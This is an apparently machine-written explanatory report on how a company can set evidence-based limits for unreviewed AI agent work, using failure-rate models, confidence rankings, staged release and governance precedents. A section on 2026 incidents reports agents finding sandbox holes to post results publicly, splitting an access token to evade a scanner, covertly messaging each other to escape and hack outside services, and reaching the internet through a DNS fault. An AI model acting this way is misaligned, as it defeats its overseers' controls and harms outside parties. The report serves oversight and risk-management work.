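The agent's logs can help us choose the set of models, because they may show when and why a run went wrong. If failures come mainly from lost connections and misread file names, and are about as common on short tasks as on long ones, the ceiling model belongs near the centre of the set. If agents usually go wrong in their first few steps, even among tasks of similar difficulty, that favours the Weibull model. Agents' tendency to pass or fail the same task every time suggests that difficulty matters, as the log-logistic model assumes, but it does not show that the curve has the log-logistic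 shape.

On present evidence, the Weibull belongs at the medium level at least as much as the ceiling model does. Ord and Hamilton both find its account of failure more natural, whereas METR's analyst chose the height of the ceiling loosely. A company that ranks the Weibull last should have evidence from its own logs to support that ranking.

A different tolerable failure rate can change which model's position matters most. If the clinics, which tolerate at most one failure in 2,000 messages, used the same agent, the log-logistic model would allow tasks of about four seconds, and adding the ceiling model would rule out unreviewed work. The clinics would therefore have to argue mainly about where the ceiling model belongs.

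The cost of a failure also affects the calculation twice. If it rises from $500 to $5,000, the break-even failure rate falls to 0.1%, and the higher stakes may also require more confidence. At low confidence the limit would fall to nine seconds, and at medium confidence no task would qualify. Counting the cost twice is defensible because the break-even rate covers failures that the chosen model predicts, while the confidence level protects against having chosen the wrong model. But managers who have already lowered the tolerable rate "to be safe" add a second margin when they also require more confidence.

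### How earthquake assessors argue about models

Nuclear engineers have a formal procedure for this kind of argument. In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Experts disagreed within each study, and the studies' average estimates also differed significantly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Its 1997 recommendations became known as the SSHAC process, and the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) contains the current version.

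The process has four levels of increasing complexity and cost. In a level 3 study, proponent experts argue for particular models, but a separate team of integrators decides which models go into the logic tree and how much weight each receives. A peer review panel follows the work throughout. The participants hold one workshop on the main issues and available data, another on alternative models, and a third on feedback about preliminary results.

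The integrators try to represent "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations" rather than choose a single one or count votes. This resembles a nested family of sets, with the best-supported estimates in the middle and the least likely defensible ones at the edge. The main difference is that a logic tree needs a numerical weight for every branch, while the confidence approach needs only a ranking.

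Assessors have used the process in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan as well as the United States, so regulators evidently find it workable. But large earthquakes are too rare for anyone to check whether its estimates are accurate. A company with an AI agent is better placed, because it can test some of its failure models' predictions on several hundred short tasks.

It can also copy the division of roles without paying for a full study. One analyst could argue for the Weibull model and another for the log-logistic. Someone with no stake in the launch date could decide the order, and an outside reviewer could check the reasons.

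### The mean or a high percentile

A logic tree produces many hazard estimates, but engineers can build to only one design. According to Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues, many studies publish results for the mean, the median and several percentiles, and a wider spread shows greater uncertainty. The engineers or their regulator still have to choose which result to design for.

The choice would greatly affect how long a task the example agent could do without review. Suppose the integrators give the log-logistic model a weight of 55%, the ceiling model 25% and the Weibull 20%. The company could leave tasks of up to 2.4 minutes unreviewed if it used the median failure rate, about 1.4 minutes if it used the mean, and only 31 seconds if it used the 84th percentile.

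The mean fits cost-benefit analysis, but some people prefer a high percentile because they want to know how much of the experts' uncertainty the design covers. The mean alone doesn't show this, because its percentile depends on how widely the estimates vary. In a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, the mean is at about the 69th percentile if the 84th percentile is 2.7 times the median, and at about the 93rd if the 84th percentile is 20 times the median. When experts disagree as widely as in the second case, designing to the 84th percentile is less cautious than designing to the mean.

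The choice between the mean and a percentile also affects how much an owner gains from investigating a site. Under a mean rule, two sites with the same mean hazard get the same design, even if geologists understand one much better than the other. Under a percentile rule, an owner who narrows the uncertainty without changing the mean can often build more cheaply. Likewise, a company would often gain more from further testing of its agent if it used a percentile rather than the mean.

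With only a few models, however, a small change in their weights can change a percentile sharply. If the integrators moved five points of weight from the Weibull to the ceiling model, the task limit based on the 84th percentile would rise from 31 seconds to about a minute, while the limit based on the mean would rise only from 1.4 to about 1.5 minutes. A percentile is therefore a poor choice for the example agent unless the integrators can defend weights that precise.

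### Who should set the cautiousness

Hill argues that experts should rank the models by confidence and that policy-makers should decide how cautious to be. A single set of models mixes the two judgements. If an analyst gives managers a set without the Weibull model, the managers cannot tell whether the analyst has evidence against that model or is willing to take the risk of leaving it out. With nested sets, the analyst can report how well the evidence supports each set, and the managers can decide how much support they need.

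The IPCC's confidence levels can already help governments decide how wide a set of models to guard against. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, uses the example of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC has high confidence that the warming is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. A government planning for the worst cases might therefore not want to rely on the 5°C limit.

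*Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, by Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, suggests dividing these decisions three ways at an insurer. The shareholders' appetite for uncertainty ultimately determines the cautiousness function, senior managers decide how to measure stakes, and the science department builds and groups the sets of models. A company with an AI agent could divide the work this way if it bears all the losses itself. But shareholders should not decide how much uncertainty the clinics' patients must accept. Where failures harm other people, a regulator should set the minimum level of confidence after hearing from those who would be harmed.

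Facts and values are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because someone has to decide how much evidence counts as "high confidence", and that decision partly reflects how bad a mistake would be. Roussos and colleagues recommend judging confidence levels by the amount of evidence. Two people may both put a dancer's chance of winning a contest at 30% to 50%, but only the one who has watched the contestants for years deserves high confidence. By that standard, three curves fitted to one set of software tasks may not deserve high confidence for an agent that does other work, even if the company considers all three.

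### Preventing a convenient choice

A developer that wants its agent to do long tasks without review can misuse the approach by putting the Weibull model last without a good reason, calling weak evidence "high confidence", or measuring the stakes one task at a time so that they never exceed $500.

Splitting up the decision among teams is harder to notice. If the company divides a million tasks a year among 50 teams, each team has about 55 tasks a day and $27,000 at stake, low enough for the 2.4-minute limit. But all 50 teams depend on the same failure model. If the Weibull model is right and every task takes 2.4 minutes, the company will lose about $7.5 million a year. It should add up the stakes across every team whose agents could fail for the same reason.

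The company should fix its cautiousness function before it sees any results and use the same function for all its agents, so that a manager cannot become bolder just because one agent has tested badly. People whose pay depends on the launch can argue for a model but should not rank the models. Whoever moves a model to an outer set should give a written reason that someone else could check, such as a pattern in the logs. The company should also report the limit at every confidence level, so that readers can see that it is 31 seconds or a minute depending on whether the Weibull is ranked last.

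A regulator could go further and require every developer to include certain models. As the insurance simulation suggested, a shared list could lead companies to make the same mistakes, so developers should be free to add models but not to remove them. Under maxmin, adding a model can never lengthen the permitted tasks, whereas in an average, near-copies of the log-logistic model would dilute the Weibull's weight. A developer could still gain by padding the list if the confidence levels depended on the number of models, as they did in the hurricane example. Enough near-copies would then move the Weibull to a higher level. The regulator should therefore require developers to assign models to levels by the evidence for each model.

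## Writing the threshold so that it can be revised

Once a company has chosen its models and its decision rule, it needs a written threshold that staff can follow and a regulator can check without repeating the analysis. For the example agent, working on 200 short tasks a day, the threshold could look like this:

| Part of the rule | Entry for the example agent | What a regulator can check |
|---|---|---|
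| Task class | File conversions and record updates that take a skilled person up to 31 seconds and that staff can undo | Whether the logs contain other kinds of work |
| Tolerable failure rate | 1% per task, from a $5 saving and a $500 loss | What past failures cost |
| Models considered | Log-logistic, Weibull and ceiling | Whether the list is older than the test results |
| Decision rule | Skip the review only if every model still on the list gives a failure rate of 1% or less | The calculation |
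| Evidence required | Failures counted on the company's own tasks | A sample of the graded tasks |
| Expiry date | After 90 days, or when the AI model, its tools or its instructions change | Version numbers in the logs |

The task class is the hardest entry to write because nobody knows exactly how long a person would need for a task that no person is going to do. A wrong estimate matters because, under the Weibull model, a two-minute task misclassified as a 30-second one fails 2.2% of the time. The company should therefore define the class by something its software can recognise in advance, such as the type of request, and time people on a sample of each type.

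An expiry date needs both a calendar limit and a list of events that end the permission early. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies to its most capable models, has both. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company formally reviews the framework at least once every 12 months, and must also update it if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. A yearly review alone would be too slow for an agent whose underlying AI model changes every three months. Rules can also stay in force after the systems they were written for have been replaced. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI described its original Preparedness Framework, largely written in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

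The rule should also state who can change it. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to a Chinese news article by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs add a dissent report, in which someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety argument. The training team has to respond, and each senior reviewer can then veto the run. A company with an agent could similarly let any one reviewer veto a decision to lengthen the permitted tasks, and let any one reviewer shorten them.

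### Releasing the agent in stages

The example agent may do 31-second tasks alone under all three models, but the models extrapolate from tests that may not resemble the company's work. The company should start by reviewing everything the agent does and giving it only work that staff can undo.

| Stage | Longest unreviewed task | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | At most six failures in 300 reviewed tasks of about 31 seconds |
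| 2 | 31 seconds | A score of +288 on reviewed one-minute tasks, which excludes the Weibull model |
| 3 | About 1 minute | Exclusion of the ceiling model, using about 4,200 reviewed tasks of about 2.4 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 minutes | None, because no remaining model allows longer tasks |

The check in stage 1 is deliberately loose. Even the Weibull model predicts only about three failures in 300 such tasks, so seven or more would suggest that all the models are wrong about this kind of work. An agent that fails 4% of the time would pass the check less than one time in 20.

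Stage 2 uses a stopping rule instead of the fixed number of tasks that a simple count needs. In the 1940s Abraham Wald, the statistician behind the maxmin approach, devised a test that lets people look at the results after every task, because its limits already allow for the repeated looks. For one-minute tasks it works like this:

1. Start the score at zero.
2. Add 1 for each success and subtract 111 for each failure.
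3. If the score reaches +288, drop the Weibull model and raise the limit to about a minute.
4. If the score falls to −224 or below, keep the reviews until the AI model changes.
5. If neither has happened after 1,500 tasks, keep the reviews.

The points come from the two models' failure rates, 0.49% for the log-logistic and 1.48% for the Weibull. A success is about 1% more probable under the log-logistic model, and a failure is about three times as probable under the Weibull, so one failure offsets 111 successes. A score of +288 means that the results are 18 times as probable under the log-logistic model as under the Weibull.

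An agent with no failures passes after 288 tasks, and each failure adds 112 tasks to that number. An agent that fails three of the first 112 tasks fails the test immediately. An agent that follows the log-logistic model passes about 93% of the time, and one that follows the Weibull model passes about 5% of the time. The test takes roughly 550 tasks on average under the log-logistic model and under 400 under the Weibull, fewer than the 730 in the fixed-size test. At 50 one-minute tasks a day, the company would usually have a result within two weeks.

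Excluding the Weibull model does not prove that the failure rate is below 1%. An agent with a true rate of 1.2%, which none of the three models predicts, would still pass about 16% of the time, and the company would lose an average of $1 on each unreviewed task. That risk is tolerable here, but a company with more at stake should use the direct upper bound instead.

Stage 4 may not be worth pursuing. At 50 tasks a day, collecting 4,200 reviewed tasks takes 84 days, almost as long as an AI model stays in use if the supplier replaces it every three months.

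After the reviews stop, the company learns of failures only from complaints, damage or spot checks. Suppose it still reviews one task in 20, chosen at random, and restores full review after three failures in 100 checked tasks. With an agent that fails 0.49% of the time, about one in 75 batches of 100 checked tasks would trigger a false alarm. If an update raised the failure rate to 5%, ten checks a day would find the third failure after about six days on average. By then, about 57 unreviewed tasks would have failed, at a cost of $28,500. Spot checks are a poor defence against sudden changes, so the company should return to stage 1 whenever the AI model changes, without waiting for failures.

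### Deciding the next step in advance

Coastal planners also have to act before they know which model is right. Kopp and colleagues describe "adaptation pathways", which begin with low-regret measures and set out what to do as conditions approach particular thresholds. The best-known example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London and the estuary from flooding for the rest of the century.

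The agency monitors ten indicators so that it does not have to rely on one forecast of sea-level rise. They include the sea level, the height of storm surges, the condition of the flood defences and how often the Thames Barrier has to close. If the indicators change faster than expected, the agency can bring the next measure forward. In a 2023 update, it moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also set 2040 as the date for deciding what to do with the barrier, because a replacement would take decades to plan and build.

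The lead time is the most useful part of the plan to copy. Suppose the company has moved its reviewers to other jobs and needs four weeks to bring them back. If the agent's failure rate jumps to 5% and the company keeps it running, about 280 of the 5,600 tasks in those weeks will fail, costing $140,000. To avoid this, the company must either keep enough trained reviewers to restore the checks at once or be ready to stop the agent.

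The Thames planners add each year's measurements to a record of the same sea, but when a supplier replaces an AI model, much of the old record may no longer apply. The clinics that tolerate one failure in 19,000 messages would need about 104 days of traffic to collect enough evidence, even if they checked every message and found no failures. If the model changes every three months, each version will be replaced before they finish. Sea level also rises slowly enough for people to anticipate a trigger, whereas a software update can change an agent's failure rate overnight. A pathway for an agent therefore needs a step for each new version as well as one for each warning sign.

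### What driverless cars have and have not shown

Regulators of driverless cars have granted permission in stages for years. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one and a third for public use. In October 2023 the department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information about its cars. Staged permission depends on honest reports because the regulator learns of most incidents from the company's own records.

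Waymo, the largest American operator, now has strong crash statistics for some outcomes. In 2025 its researchers published results for 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar roads. The confidence interval ran from roughly 40% to 99%, which shows a clear improvement of uncertain size. The analysis was Waymo's own and depends on its estimate of the human crash rate, but a modest error in that estimate would not explain so large a gap.

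The evidence on deaths is weaker. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a driver, less than half of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. At the American road death rate those researchers used, that distance would result in about 1.4 deaths on average, so cars no safer than human drivers would have about a one-in-four chance of causing none. The mileage also combines many versions of the software, and most of it comes from a few cities with mild weather.

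A company using an agent should be equally careful about what its evidence covers. Good statistics on botched file conversions do not justify giving the agent access that would let it destroy a database.

### What went wrong in the tests of 2026

Several of OpenAI's agents failed in 2026 in ways the company had not tested for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods, which a limited number of staff used under monitoring. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met the limits of their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but this one often kept trying. In one case it was told to post results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub. In another, a scanner blocked it from using an access token, so it split the token into two pieces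 and had its program rejoin them later.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed some of the old situations and restored limited access. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. But it did not publish the numbers, and replays do not reproduce the original sessions exactly. One of the actions it judged low-severity was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. A company that tracks near misses should probably take such a case more seriously.

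A worse failure came in July, when models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains how. OpenAI's researchers used an internal service to supply the agents with software packages. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they used this service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. A test that scores each agent separately would not count this as a failure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that other leading developers' models had also escaped their sandboxes during testing.

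No curve fitted to passes and failures could have predicted the break-out. An autonomy threshold should therefore include a trigger that does not depend on the failure rate. If the agent fails in a way that nobody had listed, it should lose its permission to work without review until the company has added that kind of failure to its tests.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced rules of this type. For two weeks, the company had paused one form of training on the latest models it meant to release. It was also delaying its largest planned training run until smaller runs produced more evidence that its models behaved as intended. If its monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff could not show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

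On 20 September another agent got out and sent questions to an outside chatbot through a fault in the system that matches internet names to addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, staff missed it by about two hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Later that month it said it would no longer let its most advanced models reach the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

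The company has since relied less on people to react in time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Output also halts if the system itself goes down. The 35 seconds start only once somebody has decided, so a faster halt would not have fixed the delay in September. Work now also stops automatically if the monitor detects that a model in research has reached the internet, a change more relevant to that delay.

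OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before each move between stages. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think training a model to behave well is yet enough to prevent harm. During internal deployment, staff give the model access to the internet, company messages and source code, so its behaviour and the monitoring matter more. The September guidelines also require the company to have a plan for pausing all related training if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case, by which OpenAI means a structured, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI says such documentation should be required before any frontier run of this kind continues.

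These measures resemble the example company's stages, but reviewers use their judgement, rather than a count of failures, to decide whether a model advances. That may be reasonable for dangers too rare to count, but it means outsiders cannot check whether a model deserved to advance. A few months without another public break-out are weak evidence that the new system works.

### Limiting what a failure can cost

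A company can often gain more by reducing the cost of failures than by estimating their rate more accurately. Suppose automatic backups let the company undo most of the agent's mistakes and cut the average cost of a failure from $500 to $100. The break-even failure rate rises from 1% to 5%, and the longest task that is acceptable under all three models goes from 31 seconds to nearly 8 minutes. The models' limits also differ less, because 5% is closer to the middle of the curves. The log-logistic limit is 17 minutes, about 2.2 times the Weibull limit, compared with 4.6 times at 1%.

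Limits on the agent's spending and access work best when the agent cannot argue with or bypass them. Rabanser and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that made an unauthorised purchase without asking for the required confirmation. A payment card with a $50 limit would have capped the possible loss however the agent behaved. Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach likewise prevents their misuse more reliably than scanning for them, because a scanner can miss a disguised credential, such as the token that the long-running model split in two.

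Independent checks can replace some human reviews. Suppose an automated check costs 50 cents a task and catches 80% of failures before they do harm. Skipping the human review now saves $4.50, and only one failure in five costs the company $500, so the break-even failure rate is 4.5%. If the check catches only 40%, the break-even rate drops to 1.5%, just above the Weibull estimate for one-minute tasks. The company has to plant failures to measure what share the check catches. It should also be wary of a check that runs on the same AI model as the agent, since both may misread the same file. Outside auditors can check the threshold itself. OpenAI has backed California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors.

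Liability insurance limits what the company pays but does not make the agent more reliable. Over a million one-minute tasks, failures cost about $2.4 million under the log-logistic model and $7.4 million under the Weibull. If an insurer covers everything above $5 million and considers the models equally likely, the premium has to be at least $1.2 million. At that premium, the company's worst result improves from a $2.4 million loss to a $1.2 million loss, and its best result falls from a $2.6 million gain to a gain of about $1.4 million. The insurer may charge more because one bad update could produce claims from many customers at once. Insurance makes it more likely that other people injured by failures are compensated, but it should not raise the tolerable failure rate.

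### Signs that a threshold is failing

| Problem | Sign |
|---|---|
| The tests no longer match the work | Live tasks include types that the tests lack, or spot checks find more failures than the tests predicted |
| Failures happen together | Several failures on one day with the same cause |
| Staff do not report near misses | Spot checks imply far more failures than staff have reported |
| The company chose the threshold to fit the product | Someone changed the limit, the models or the cost of a failure after seeing the results |

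Some of these signs can be checked with simple arithmetic. With 200 tasks a day and a failure rate of 0.5%, the company should expect about one failure a day. If failures were independent, a day with five or more would happen about once every nine months, so two such days in a month would suggest a shared cause.

The company can estimate under-reporting in a similar way. If it checks one task in 20 and finds three failures in a month, there were probably around 60 in all, though an estimate based on three failures is rough. If staff reported ten, most failures are going unreported. A fall in reports can therefore be bad news, especially if people expect to be blamed for making them. OpenAI's stated policy is to investigate any breach of its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm. Any employee can propose an incident for public disclosure, and an internal safety group settles disagreements.

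A threshold chosen to suit the product is harder to detect, because each change may come with a plausible reason. The cost assigned to a failure needs particular attention, because few people outside the company could tell whether a new figure was honest. In the example, lowering it from $500 to $330 would let one-minute tasks through under every model. Pressure from competitors can also lead a company to relax its threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rival's release may change how many sales a company loses by being cautious, but it does not change how often the company's own agent fails. Anyone who relaxes a threshold should have to record which number changed, what evidence prompted the change and whether that evidence existed before the agent's results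 came in.
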